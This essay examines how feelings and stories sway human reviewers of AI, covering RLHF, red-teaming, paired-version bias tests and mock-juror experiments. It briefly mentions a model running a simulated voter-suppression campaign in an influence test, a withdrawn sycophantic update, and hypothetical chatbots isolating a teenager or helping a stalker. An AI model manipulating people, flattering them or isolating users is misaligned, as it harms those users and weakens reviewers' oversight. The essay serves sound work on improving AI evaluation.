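# How emotion and stories sway human reviewers of AI, and how to design reviews that resist it

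## What human reviewers of AI judge, and how feelings and stories can affect them

In human review of AI, people judge an AI system or its output, and their verdicts are used to train models, find faults before release and decide whether a system may stay in use. Reviewers range from freelancers paid by the hour to virologists. Their criteria usually concern accuracy, safety or usefulness. Emotional distortion is a change in a reviewer's verdict caused by emotional or narrative features that the review's criteria treat as irrelevant.

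Suppose a mother writes to a chatbot late at night. Her ten-month-old has had a cough for three days, nobody in the house has slept, and she wants to know whether a spoonful of honey would help. One answer opens with sympathy for her hard night and praise for how carefully she is looking after her child, then recommends half a teaspoon of honey in warm water before bed. The other has no greeting or kind word, and says not to give honey to a child under twelve months because it can contain spores that cause infant botulism. A rater (a reviewer who scores or compares outputs) sees the two side by side and has to pick the better one.

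The plain answer is right, and following the warm one could put the baby in hospital. A rater who knows about botulism or looks it up will probably choose correctly. A rater who doesn't know about it and has many comparisons left has only the two texts to go on, and the warm one is much nicer to read.

The mother and her rater are invented, but people do have this job. Nieman Lab described the work of Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California who takes gigs on the platform Outlier. She works mostly in 30-minute blocks, reading real, anonymised chat histories from products such as Meta AI or ChatGPT and rating the model's responses with a rubric, a written set of scoring criteria. Most of her projects paid between $17 and $20 an hour. Because the chats are real, some of them include people's troubles, and raters have to read emotional material.

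### Four kinds of review

Picking between the two honey answers is preference rating, in which a rater compares or scores outputs. Each verdict may take only minutes, and the rater almost never learns what the user did next. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

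Adversarial testing overlaps with red-teaming, which is deliberately trying to make a model behave badly in order to find its faults. Some red-teamers are crowd workers and some are specialists. For the same two models, Anthropic had experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and then score them. They scored uplift, or how much the model added, from 0 (nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). They scored feasibility from 0 (fundamental errors at several steps) to 3 (a plan that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes). The experts were therefore scoring stories they had helped to produce, each with an actor who has a goal, a chain of events and an ending.

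Influence tests measure how far a model can change what people believe or do. Developers can run them by measuring volunteers before and after they interact with the model, but often use stand-ins for people instead. Anthropic placed a version of its model with reduced safety training in a simulated social media environment and told it to run a campaign over several weeks. In one scenario the model had to depress turnout for a candidate, and in another it had to inflame social divisions with emotionally charged messages. Other copies of Claude played the people it was trying to influence, and its execution of the campaign was scored against a rubric. The company declined to draw a firm conclusion, partly because its definition of dangerous influence depends on things that only a human participant can supply, such as whether a person comes to trust the model. People therefore matter in this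 kind of review both as judges of the persuasion and as its possible targets.

Some reviewers decide whether to approve a system, restrict it or switch it off. They often work from a file of test scores, incident reports, expert opinions and perhaps letters from users, which other people compiled. Anthropic considers outside evaluators' findings in its launch decisions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model behaves as its developers intend) that can block even internal use of a model.

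People keep making decisions of this sort after a system is released. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity, by one or more people, aimed at reducing the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. An intervention can be as small as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, or as large as a hospital compliance officer ordering that a model be retrained. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a version of this oversight, by natural persons, for high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer needs both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to do something about it. Emotional distortion affects the understanding, so a reviewer with full authority to halt a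 system can still misjudge the case for halting it.

### Where people still come in

Models now do much of this checking. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) uses the term "AI judge" for a model that grades another system's output against stated criteria, and reserves it for questions that need interpretation. A preset rule can check the arithmetic of a drug dose, but a person or model has to read a medical note to judge whether it captured what mattered in the visit.

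People mostly set up the tests and check the results. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations, policy experts specify the persona, aims and tactics of a fictional user for a model to play. Policy experts also read the transcripts and describe how the new model's behaviour differs from its predecessor's. For the company's wider assessment of misbehaviour such as lying, automated tests generated tens of thousands of transcripts. Experts read hundreds of transcripts themselves, and models helped with the reading. OpenAI still gets some of its difficult test requests from human red-teaming, alongside automated attackers. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a project on evidence for EU rules, used two models to grade answers and compared their grades with those of two human raters who scored a random sample blind.

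Companies also still use paid raters. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors helping to improve its models, and that several had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Better-paid evaluators, who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them, are becoming a profession, as CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes. Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026).

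Human reviewers probably read a smaller share of the cases than they did a few years ago, but each reading can matter more. When a model is judged against human scores on a small sample and then grades everything else, a biased sample does more damage than a single biased grade would.

### How a rating turns into behaviour

The same multiplication happens on a larger scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After its initial training, a language model can continue almost any text, but it does not consistently answer questions well. RLHF trains it towards the outputs that raters prefer. The classic version has three steps.

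People first write good replies to thousands of prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate those replies. This gets the model to behave roughly as intended, but writing good answers is slow and expensive, whereas choosing the better of two answers is much quicker.

So the next step is to collect comparisons and train a reward model on them. The reward model is a separate model that gives any answer a number, its reward *r*. In the usual formulation, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their two numbers:

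P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the rewards are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the raters' actual choices. When a rater picks the honey recommendation, training raises the reward for that answer and lowers the reward for the botulism warning. The more confidently the reward model had predicted the opposite choice, the larger these changes are.

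In the last step, optimisation, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model stands in for the raters here, scoring far more answers than they could read. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced in the first step, so training tries to maximise the average of r − β × drift, where r is the reward model's score and β sets how heavily drift counts. Without some such restraint, the language model tends to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

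In this basic version, the reward model receives the rater's choice but not the reason for it. If the rater chose the honey answer, the data look the same whether they misjudged the facts or simply felt comforted. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* distinguishes an AI judge, which applies written criteria that a person can inspect, from a reward model, which scores without any. One careless click hardly matters among many thousands of comparisons, but averaging over more raters won't remove a leaning that most of them share.

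### From a feeling or a story to a verdict

Psychologists have proposed several ways emotional material could produce such a leaning. They developed these explanations for people in general and for audiences of stories, films and advertisements, so applying them to people who review AI is an analogy, though not a far-fetched one.

Affect, the broadest of the terms, means any feeling, from a faint sense of good or bad to a full emotion such as disgust or pity. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore suggested that people use their feelings as information, answering a hard question about something by consulting how they feel about it. A lay rater who struggles to judge whether medical advice is accurate may instead judge whether they like the answer, without noticing the swap. The feeling may also come from something other than the answer, such as disgust carried over from the previous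 transcript. But feelings are sometimes good evidence, and unease at a transcript can be the first sign that a model did something wrong. Telling whether an emotional feature itself changed the verdict therefore takes a paired-version test, in which reviewers judge the same case with and without that feature.

Vividness is how concrete, detailed and easy to picture the material is, apart from what it proves. It is thought to affect judgment through memory. People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. Suppose a red-teamer has read one transcript in which a model helped a stalker find a woman's new flat, including the street, the blue door and her dog's name. The red-teamer has also seen a table with the model's failure rate over ten thousand conversations. When the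 red-teamer writes up how serious the problem is, the transcript will come to mind well before the table.

"Apart from what it proves" is the difficult part of that definition, because concrete detail is often evidence too. If the address in the transcript was correct, it matters a great deal because it shows that the model could find her. The colour of the door only makes the scene easier to picture.

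Sympathy is concern for how someone fares and a wish for things to go well for them. In a review, it might attach to the user in the chat, a victim, the team that built the system or the system itself. It probably sways reviewers through motivated reading of the other evidence. A reviewer who wants a party to come out well may accept favourable evidence at face value and search unfavourable evidence for flaws. Suppose a panel is deciding whether to suspend a speech tool because it sometimes produces words its users didn't intend. The file includes a letter from a man who lost his voice to illness and now talks to his grandchildren through the tool. The letter is relevant to the harm a suspension would do, but not to how often the fault occurs. Even so, a reviewer who has just read it may search the error log for reasons to excuse the faults. Telling the panel to disregard the letter when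 estimating the error rate may come too late, because by then it has affected how they read everything else.

Narrative transportation is absorption in a story, to the point where its events take up the reader's attention, imagery and feeling. Adornetti (2023), in *Investigating conspiracy theories in the light of narrative persuasion*, describes narrative as a sequence of events, linked in time and by cause, that the goals and motives of characters drive towards a conclusion, so a vivid detail alone is not a story in this sense. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock give the leading account of how stories persuade, which is that absorption keeps objections from forming. A person reading an argument can stop at each claim and object to it, but an absorbed reader has less attention free for that and, in Green and Brock's words as Adornetti quotes them, "may be less aware of the real-world facts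 that contradict assertions" in the story.

A red-teamer scoring the feasibility of an attack scenario has to find the step where the plan breaks down. If the scenario reads smoothly, the red-teamer may miss that step.

Adornetti describes another mechanism, identification, in which the audience sees events through a character's eyes and takes on that character's beliefs. It differs from sympathy, since a reviewer can feel sorry for a user without sharing the user's view of what happened. In practice the two will often occur together. A moving transcript can be vivid, arouse pity and absorb the reviewer all at once, and it may be impossible to tell afterwards which of these influenced the reviewer's judgment.

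### Automation bias is a different error

Reviewers of AI are also prone to automation bias, which is undue trust in a machine because it is a machine. It is easy to confuse with the effects of emotion and stories, but it can occur without either. For example, a reviewer shows automation bias by approving a transcript without reading it because an AI judge has marked it as safe and the software is usually right.

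The honey case shows how emotional distortion differs from automation bias. Both answers come from a machine, so trust in machines gives the rater no reason to prefer either one. That trust might stop the rater from checking the facts, and the rater would then choose the warmer answer, which is one way the two errors can combine. But the warmth would be just as persuasive if a nurse had written both answers. Emotional distortion can also bias reviewers against the machine, as when a reviewer rejects a sound system after reading one horrifying transcript, whereas automation bias always favours the machine.

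Automation bias and emotional distortion need different experiments. A researcher can test for automation bias by changing what reviewers believe about a text's source while keeping the text fixed, and for emotional distortion by changing the tone or story while keeping the source fixed. Gaube and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" for stepping in when an AI output is wrong and trusting the system when it works well. Either error can undermine this, and warning reviewers not to trust the computer too much addresses only automation bias.

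## How to tell a distorted judgement from a justified reaction, and test for it

Suppose a red-teamer reads a long conversation between a companion chatbot and a lonely sixteen-year-old. No single message breaks a rule, but something about the exchange bothers her. She goes back to the start and finds that whenever the teenager mentioned a friend, the chatbot gave him a reason to distrust that friend. A colleague reads a question about vet's fees from a man whose dog is dying, feels just as bad, and marks down an answer that has nothing wrong with it. Both reviewers would probably have said at the time that the output felt off.

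Emotion itself can't be the error, since it led the red-teamer to a real fault. Reviewers need a standard for deciding which reactions to trust, but people write review criteria largely by generalising from cases that already struck them as bad. Philosophers call this kind of circle the problem of the criterion. We need a standard to identify good judgements, but we have to trust some judgements already to choose the standard. A review can't fully escape the circle, but its organisers can at least set the standard in writing before anyone judges a case and revise it only between rounds.

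### Why emotion itself is not the error

Microsoft's AI red team treats reactions like the red-teamer's as part of the work. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue that some safety questions, such as "do these outputs make me feel uncomfortable?", call for emotional intelligence. The team has posed as users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one and one who talked of self-harm, to see how chatbots would reply. These users aren't attacking the system, and a cold or glib reply could do harm even if it contained nothing a filter would catch.

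The team bases its claim that only human operators can assess the full range of such interactions on experience rather than an experiment, and models have improved since. Its narrower point, that discomfort can draw attention to a harm nobody has listed yet, is easier to accept. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of the company's expert testers felt a 2025 update was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and had to withdraw it. Still, Bullwinkel and colleagues don't let discomfort determine the score. They call harm highly subjective and say that evaluating it requires detailed policy. With experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, they were drafting guidelines that give examples of acceptable and risky replies and sort the possible harms by severity.

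Legal scholar Terry Maroney's *Why Choose?* (2015) makes a broader case for emotion, in reply to experiments in which judges ruled more favourably for sympathetic parties. The experimenters had asked whether judges follow the heart or the head, which Maroney calls "a false choice". Maroney thinks the experiments detected only the affect heuristic, in which people let quick likes and dislikes settle harder questions, and which is much narrower than emotion. A full emotion usually also contains a judgement about what has happened, and that judgement can be accurate or inaccurate, fair or unfair.

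Maroney gives the example of a judge sentencing a drug addict for fraud. The addict sincerely wants to recover, and his children will go into an underfunded foster system if he goes to prison. His victim is an elderly widow who lost her home. A conscientious judge will feel several emotions at once, each with its own reasons, and working out a sentence that respects them all is sophisticated thinking. Maroney also quotes the US Supreme Court's view that a judge may end up "exceedingly ill disposed" towards a defendant without being biased, if the dislike comes from what the judge properly learned during the case.

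This is a good objection to any review that tries to screen out feeling, but how far it applies depends on the kind of review. A panel deciding whether to withdraw a speech tool from people who rely on it is in a position much like the sentencing judge's. A rater with a few minutes per comparison has little time to deliberate that way and is more likely to be swayed by a quick liking. Maroney agrees that such liking can sway rulings on narrow legal questions where it has no place.

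### What the material proves, and what else it does

Courts have long dealt with evidence that both proves something and stirs people up. In the US federal courts, *Rule 403* allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice "substantially" outweighs its probative value (how much it helps to prove a disputed fact). The word "substantially" means the rule favours admitting evidence. The drafters' note defines unfair prejudice as an undue tendency to suggest a decision on an improper basis, "commonly, though not ...". Hurting one side isn't enough, since, as the UNC School of Government's *Prejudice, Confusion, Waste of Time [Rule 403]* points out, any evidence that a defendant committed a crime is prejudicial to the defence.

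So the problem is deciding on an improper basis, and emotion is only the usual cause. Judges' opinions don't always reflect this. Koehlert-Page (2015), in *Tell Us a Story but Don't Make it a Good One*, found that courts typically admit moving evidence when it is critically relevant, without mentioning emotion, but when they exclude evidence, they often name emotion as the problem. Koehlert-Page wants judges to rewrite such opinions and admit that predicting how evidence will affect a jury involves guesswork.

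The Supreme Court's 1997 decision in *Old Chief v. United States*, reproduced by FindLaw, shows how the weighing works. Prosecutors had charged Old Chief under a law that bars people with serious convictions from having guns. He offered to concede that he had such a conviction, so that the jury wouldn't hear that it was for an assault causing serious injury. The prosecution refused and put the full record before the jury. By five votes to four, the Court held that the trial judge should have accepted the concession, because it proved the same point without inviting jurors to convict him for being violent. A judge should therefore compare a piece of evidence with the available substitutes as well as weighing it alone. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a party could always pick the most inflammatory way of proving a point.

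The Court took care not to extend this to all vivid evidence. It wrote that "a syllogism is not a story", and that prosecutors may generally use witnesses and objects to prove what happened, even when the defence offers simply to admit it. A single account of a shooting can bear on capacity, cause, motive and intent at once, and jurors may distrust a case with gaps in it. Old Chief's earlier conviction was different because it only established his legal status and was not part of the story of the new offence.

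The organiser of an AI review can make the same comparison. When reviewers judge how much harm suspending a faulty speech tool would do, nothing fully replaces the letter from the man who uses it to talk to his grandchildren, because a usage figure doesn't convey what losing the tool would be like. They don't need the letter to estimate the error rate, because they have the error log.

But a review differs from a trial in two ways. A judge can keep a photograph from the jury, whereas in a preference rating the emotional feature is often the tone of the answer the rater has to read. The organiser of a review also has many cases and reviewers, and so can measure an effect that a judge has to guess for a single jury.

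### A working definition

Maroney writes that the best experiments on judges vary an emotional factor that has no clearly permissible bearing on the legal question. By the same logic, a reviewer's verdict counts as distorted when it changes with a feature that the review's written criteria exclude.

The definition doesn't depend on what the reviewer feels. A reviewer who cries over a transcript has made no error if she gives the same verdict she would have given after reading a dry summary. Accepting more wrong answers when they are friendly is an error, even if the reviewer feels nothing in particular.

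If the criteria are wrong, the definition can misclassify a sound judgement as distorted. For example, if the criteria exclude tone but a chatbot's tone is in fact isolating teenagers, a reviewer who marks it down for tone is right, yet the definition counts the judgement as distorted. The remedy is to let reviewers record such reactions separately from the verdict, and to use those notes when revising the criteria. The definition is also of little use where the criteria deliberately leave open how to weigh the factors, as in Maroney's sentencing case, because there may be no excluded feature to vary in a test.

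Nobody can say with much confidence whether a feature of a case changed a single verdict. That would require knowing what the same reviewer would have decided about the same case without the feature, and a reviewer who has already read the case can't come to it fresh. But an organiser can estimate how much the feature changes verdicts on average over a group of cases and reviewers.

### Running a paired-version test

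The two answers about honey from the earlier example can't serve as a test pair, because the warm answer was also the wrong one. A test needs warm and plain versions of both the dangerous recommendation and the correct warning.

The organiser has to finish the criteria before writing the test cases. For a health chatbot, the criteria might be that an answer passes if its medical claims are correct and it includes every warning a parent needs, and that greetings, praise and sympathy don't affect the verdict. To check the criteria, two people can separately mark which details in a few sample cases should affect the verdict. If they disagree about the sympathetic sentences, the criteria aren't ready.

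Language models are the obvious tool for producing the versions, but they rarely change only one thing. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked models to switch the sentiment of texts and leave everything else alone. The models also corrected typos and altered length and tone. In one example, a model changed a film review from calling the film the worst to calling it the best, but left the score at 2.

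Reber and colleagues account for a model's stray changes by rewriting twice. A model turns a plain answer into a warm one, then turns that warm answer back into a plain one. They compare the two rewritten texts and leave out the original. Since the model has corrected the typos in both texts, that difference cancels. This depends on the model making the same sort of stray changes in both directions, and on those changes having the same effect on the score whether the text is warm or plain. The method was developed for reward models. Using it to prepare texts for people is a reasonable extension, but some stray changes may not cancel.

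A person therefore still has to check the facts. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test can list every claim, recommendation and caveat in each version. An expert then decides the correct verdict on each rewritten text without seeing its partner. Judging the original isn't enough, because any warning the model dropped in the first rewrite will be missing from both versions. If the expert gives the two texts different verdicts, the organiser discards the pair. It also helps to have a few other people rate how warm each text is, to check that the warm versions are noticeably warmer.

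Each reviewer then sees every case once, in either its warm or its plain version, assigned at random so that half of the reviewer's cases are warm and half are plain. A reviewer who saw both versions would recognise the second and might repeat the first verdict. Because each reviewer judges equal numbers of warm and plain cases, a reviewer's leniency affects both conditions equally and isn't mistaken for an effect of warmth.

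The organiser needs to know in advance which outputs are sound and which are defective, and the test needs to include both. If every output is defective and reviewers accept more of the warm ones, the organiser can't tell whether warmth made the defects harder to notice or made reviewers more willing to accept any output.

### A worked example

The following audit is invented. Forty reviewers each judge 80 answers to parents' health questions, 40 defective and 40 sound. Every answer has a neutral and an emotional version, and 20 reviewers see each version. That gives 800 judgements of defective answers in each version. Reviewers accept 30% of the defective answers (240 of 800) in the neutral version and 38% (304 of 800) in the emotional one, a difference of 8 percentage points.

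If all the judgements were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 800 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 800) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 3 to 13 points.

The verdicts aren't independent, though, because 20 of them in each version concern the same answer, and one oddly persuasive text can shift all 20. The simplest correction is to subtract each answer's acceptance rate in the neutral version from its rate in the emotional one, and to treat the 40 differences as the data. If *s* is their standard deviation, the interval is 8 ± 2.02 × *s*/√40.

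With 20 judgements on each side, chance alone would give an *s* of about 15 points, which produces the earlier interval of 3 to 13. But warmth probably helps some answers more than others, which would increase *s*. If *s* is 22 points, the interval widens to about 1 to 15, and if it is 25, to about 0 to 16. The average effect is 8 points in every case, but the wider the interval, the less confident anyone can be that the effect would reappear with 40 new answers. Writing more cases would help more than hiring more reviewers. In the 25-point case, even an unlimited number of reviewers would leave an interval of about 2 to 14, because the test would still contain only 40 defective answers.

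Repeating the check for each reviewer shows whether the effect is widespread or comes from a handful of people, and whether some reviewers react against warmth while others are swayed by it. A mixed-effects regression can account for both kinds of clustering by letting the effect vary by answer and by reviewer. Leaving out one answer at a time also shows whether the result depends on any single answer.

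Reviewers accept 90% of the sound answers in the neutral version and 94% in the emotional one, so warmth makes them more accurate on sound answers but less accurate on defective ones. Overall accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, and an organiser who looked only at that figure could easily conclude that emotion had made almost no difference.

### Discrimination and threshold

Accuracy combines two things that signal detection theory measures separately: how well a reviewer tells sound answers from defective ones, and how readily the reviewer accepts an answer. Gaube and colleagues suggest treating human monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. In this model, each answer gives the reviewer an overall impression of soundness. Sound answers tend to give a stronger impression than defective ones, but the two ranges overlap, so some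 verdicts will be wrong wherever the reviewer draws the line. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from sound and defective answers, in standard deviations. The threshold is where the reviewer draws the line, and *c* measures its position relative to the midpoint between the two averages.

The formulas need a function *z*, which turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.50) is 0 and *z*(0.90) is about 1.282. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses them to score people who check AI-assisted work for errors. With acceptance as the positive response, they are

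d′ = *z*(sound accepted) − *z*(defective accepted)

*c* = −½ [*z*(sound accepted) + *z*(defective accepted)].

In the neutral version, d′ is 1.282 − (−0.524), or about 1.81, and *c* is −½ (1.282 − 0.524), or about −0.38. *c* is zero when the reviewer leans neither way, negative when the reviewer accepts readily, and positive when the reviewer demands more before accepting. The last column of the table shows a different result the same audit might have produced.

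| | Neutral version | Emotional version | Emotional version, alternative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answers accepted | 90% | 94% | 86% |
| Defective answers accepted | 30% | 38% | 38% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 78% | 74% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.81 | 1.86 | 1.39 |
| Threshold (*c*) | −0.38 | −0.62 | −0.39 |

In the main result, warmth lowered the reviewers' threshold for accepting an answer and left their discrimination about the same. If the judgements are independent, the 95% interval for the change in d′ runs from about −0.17 to 0.28, and for the change in *c* from about −0.36 to −0.14. Clustering would widen both intervals. In the alternative result, reviewers accept exactly as many defective answers as in the main result, but their threshold has hardly moved and they have become worse at telling good answers from bad.

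The remedies differ because a reviewer with a lowered threshold can still tell sound answers from defective ones. If the organiser could get the reviewers in the main result back to a *c* of −0.38, perhaps by showing them how many defective answers they had let through, they would accept about 29% of the defective emotional answers and still accept about 90% of the sound ones. If the reviewers in the alternative case became strict enough to get back to accepting 30% of defective answers, they would accept only 81% of the sound ones. These reviewers need help seeing the faults, such as a reference to check claims against or more time per case.

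Returning to the neutral threshold isn't necessarily the right goal either. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the standard formula for the best threshold, which depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Adapted to this audit, with half the answers defective, it comes to

best *c* = ln(cost of accepting a defective answer / cost of rejecting a sound one) / d′.

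The neutral threshold makes sense if rejecting a sound answer is about twice as bad as accepting a defective one, and the emotional threshold makes sense if it is about three times as bad. Both weightings seem backwards for medical advice to parents. If accepting a defective answer were five times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the best *c* would be about 0.89, and reviewers would accept roughly half of the sound answers and under 4% of the defective ones. The paired-version test can therefore show that warmth shifted the threshold by a quarter of a unit without showing that the threshold was already much too low.

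*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with this structure that used AI models as the reviewers. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations for 19 requests. Each recommendation either met all of the user's requirements or broke exactly one, and the models could always see the customer review that exposed the fault. The researchers presented some recommendations with no account of how the assistant had checked its work, and others with a step-by-step account. For the faulty recommendations, that account falsely claimed that the assistant had re-examined the requirement the restaurant failed.

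The detailed accounts made the models stricter. The models caught at least 99% of the faulty recommendations with or without an account. When the evidence didn't state which restaurant each customer review described, they wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations without an account and 60% with the most detailed one. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, although d′ rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.68. (The researchers count rejection as the positive response, so a falling *c* means a stricter reviewer, the reverse of the table above.) The researchers estimate that a detailed account would be worth including only if missing a fault were about fifteen times as bad as raising a false alarm.

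No human judged these items, and an account of diligent checking isn't an emotional appeal, so the result doesn't show how warmth or pity would affect a person. But the method can be used with human reviewers. Chen and colleagues also recorded whether each rejection of a faulty recommendation cited the broken requirement, and 98% did. Human reviewers could give reasons too, which would help show whether a stricter group is finding faults or just rejecting more.

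A reviewer who accepts all 20 sound answers in one version has an acceptance rate of 100%, which makes *z* infinite. The usual correction adds half a judgement to the count and one to the total, giving 20.5 out of 21, or about 98%. The resulting d′ is usable, but a reviewer can't learn much about their own susceptibility from 20 answers.

### How the test goes wrong

The most common problem is that the versions being compared differ in content, and even careful researchers run into it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either assertively or cautiously, then paid crowdworkers to mark the errors. The crowdworkers were more likely to miss factual errors in the assertive answers. This is direct evidence from paid lay raters, but it concerns confidence of tone, which is at most related to emotion.

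The instruction to be cautious also changed what the models said. They refused 24% of requests, compared with 3.5% without the instruction, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues therefore excluded the refusals and annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, so relying on the crowdworkers alone would have badly misled them.

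Two versions of a case can state the same relevant facts and still lead reviewers to infer different ones. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the example of calling a country a democracy, which also changes people's beliefs about where it is. If the emotional version of a case says that the mother is in tears at three in the morning, a reviewer may infer that she is too tired to follow a long answer, and so have a good reason to mark one down. Stating in both versions that she is exhausted would remove most of this difference.

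Any rewording can change a verdict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the scores that the same person gave to two requests with the same meaning but different wording. About one pair in six differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale for harm. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. In a paired-version test, this instability could be mistaken for an effect of emotion. Including some pairs of neutral versions that differ only in wording shows how much verdicts change when the emotional content stays the same.

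Reviewers may also guess what is being tested and change their judgements as a result. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) lists these "experimenter demand effects" among the problems that a study's design has to deal with. A reviewer who notices that half the answers are gushing may try to please the organiser, or may overcorrect and mark warm answers down. Someone who overcorrects during the audit may favour warm answers again the following week, so a finding of no effect means little if the reviewers knew what was being tested. It's better to tell reviewers in general terms that some of their cases are checks, scatter the test cases through ordinary work, and ask afterwards what they thought the checks were for.

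The hardest failure to repair occurs when the criteria don't specify whether tone matters. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them to rate the same items again won't reveal the disagreement. If the instructions in the worked example had been only "accept helpful answers", some of the 8 points might have come from reviewers who believed a helpful answer should offer comfort, and no analysis of the verdicts could separate them from reviewers misled by the warmth. A company that wants its health chatbot to be kind can score kindness separately and still reject any answer that recommends honey for a ten-month-old, however kind it is.

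## Graphic evidence and sympathetic parties: experiments with jurors and judges

Psychologists and legal scholars have run courtroom versions of the paired-version test since the 1970s. They give mock jurors (research participants who read or watch trial material and give a verdict) the same case with or without a gruesome photograph, or give judges the same legal question involving either a likeable or a repellent person. Mock jurors are lay people and judges are professionals in another field, so this evidence applies to AI review only by analogy.

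### Photographs of injuries

David Bright and Jane Goodman-Delahunty's *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (2006) tested whether gruesome photographs made mock jurors more likely to convict in a criminal case. Of the jurors who saw no photographs, 8.8% voted to convict, compared with 38.2% of those who saw neutral photographs and 41.2% of those who saw gruesome ones. Most of the increase therefore appeared even when the photographs were neutral.

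If horror had produced the convictions, the neutral group should have voted much like the group with no photographs. Perhaps jurors respond to any photograph because it makes the alleged crime easier to picture or the prosecution's case look better documented. That would be an effect of vividness more than of emotion. But the experiment can't rule out an extra effect of gruesomeness. The percentages fit groups of 34 people, with 14, 13 and 3 convictions. The gruesome and neutral groups would then differ by one vote, and the margin of error on that difference would be about 23 percentage points in either direction.

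The organiser of an AI review could easily make the same mistake. Suppose reviewers judge an incident more severely when the report includes a distressing screenshot than when it includes none. Before attributing the difference to distress, the organiser would need to test a third version of the report, with a screenshot that isn't distressing.

Jessica Salerno's *Seeing Red* (2017) comes closer to isolating the emotion, because it changed the colour of the photographs but kept what they showed. According to the summary in Salerno and Phalen's *The Impact Of Gruesome Photographs On Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses* (2020), colour photographs of a murder victim made mock jurors more likely to convict than testimony about the injuries alone did. The same photographs in black and white did not have this effect, and they aroused less disgust. Colour carries some information, but hardly any about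 who committed the murder, and the black-and-white photographs documented the case about as well. It's therefore hard to explain the result by what the colour photographs documented.

Salerno also varied the strength of the defence case. Mock jurors who only heard about the injuries were less likely to convict when the defence was strong. Among those who saw the photographs, a strong defence made much less difference. That looks like a loss of discrimination, since these jurors responded less to the quality of the evidence. Saul Kassin and David Garfield found a change of threshold in 1991, when a videotaped crime scene roused mock jurors' emotions and led them to set a lower standard of proof. Emotional evidence can apparently have either effect, and two experiments aren't enough to tell when to expect which.

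### How disgust can colour other evidence

A photograph might also affect how jurors interpret unrelated evidence. Salerno and Phalen tested this with material from a real lawsuit. A man's car had left the road and hit a guardrail, which broke loose, went through the front of the car and severed his leg. He sued the manufacturer. Both sides agreed about the injury and its cause, but disagreed about whether the company had knowingly cut corners by making a component smaller. A picture of the leg couldn't help jurors decide that.

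The researchers analysed the answers of 211 online participants. All read the medical details and saw neutral photographs of the car and the guardrail. Some also saw a photograph of medical staff working on the severed leg, in colour or in black and white. Participants gave a verdict and rated how far they agreed with ten claims unrelated to the injury, for example that the company knew the component was unsafe.

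People who saw the photograph of the leg reported more disgust. The more disgust people reported, the more they agreed with the plaintiff's unrelated claims and the less they agreed with the company's, and both patterns were associated with finding the company liable. Yet the photograph had no significant overall effect on verdicts (p = .43). It didn't raise damages either. The average award was about $6.0 million among those who saw the leg and $7.1 million among those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The black-and-white version had no different effect from the colour one, so the most promising remedy from the earlier study did not replicate.

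The photograph raised disgust, and disgust went with verdicts for the plaintiff, but the photograph didn't change the verdicts. The researchers decided at random who saw the leg, so the picture caused the extra disgust, but that doesn't show that disgust affected the verdicts. People already inclined to blame the company might have reported more disgust at the injury and also sided with the plaintiff on everything else. Or disgust might have pushed some people towards the plaintiff, while others resented what looked like a play for their sympathy. The data fit both explanations, but don't support the simpler claim that the picture changed the outcome.

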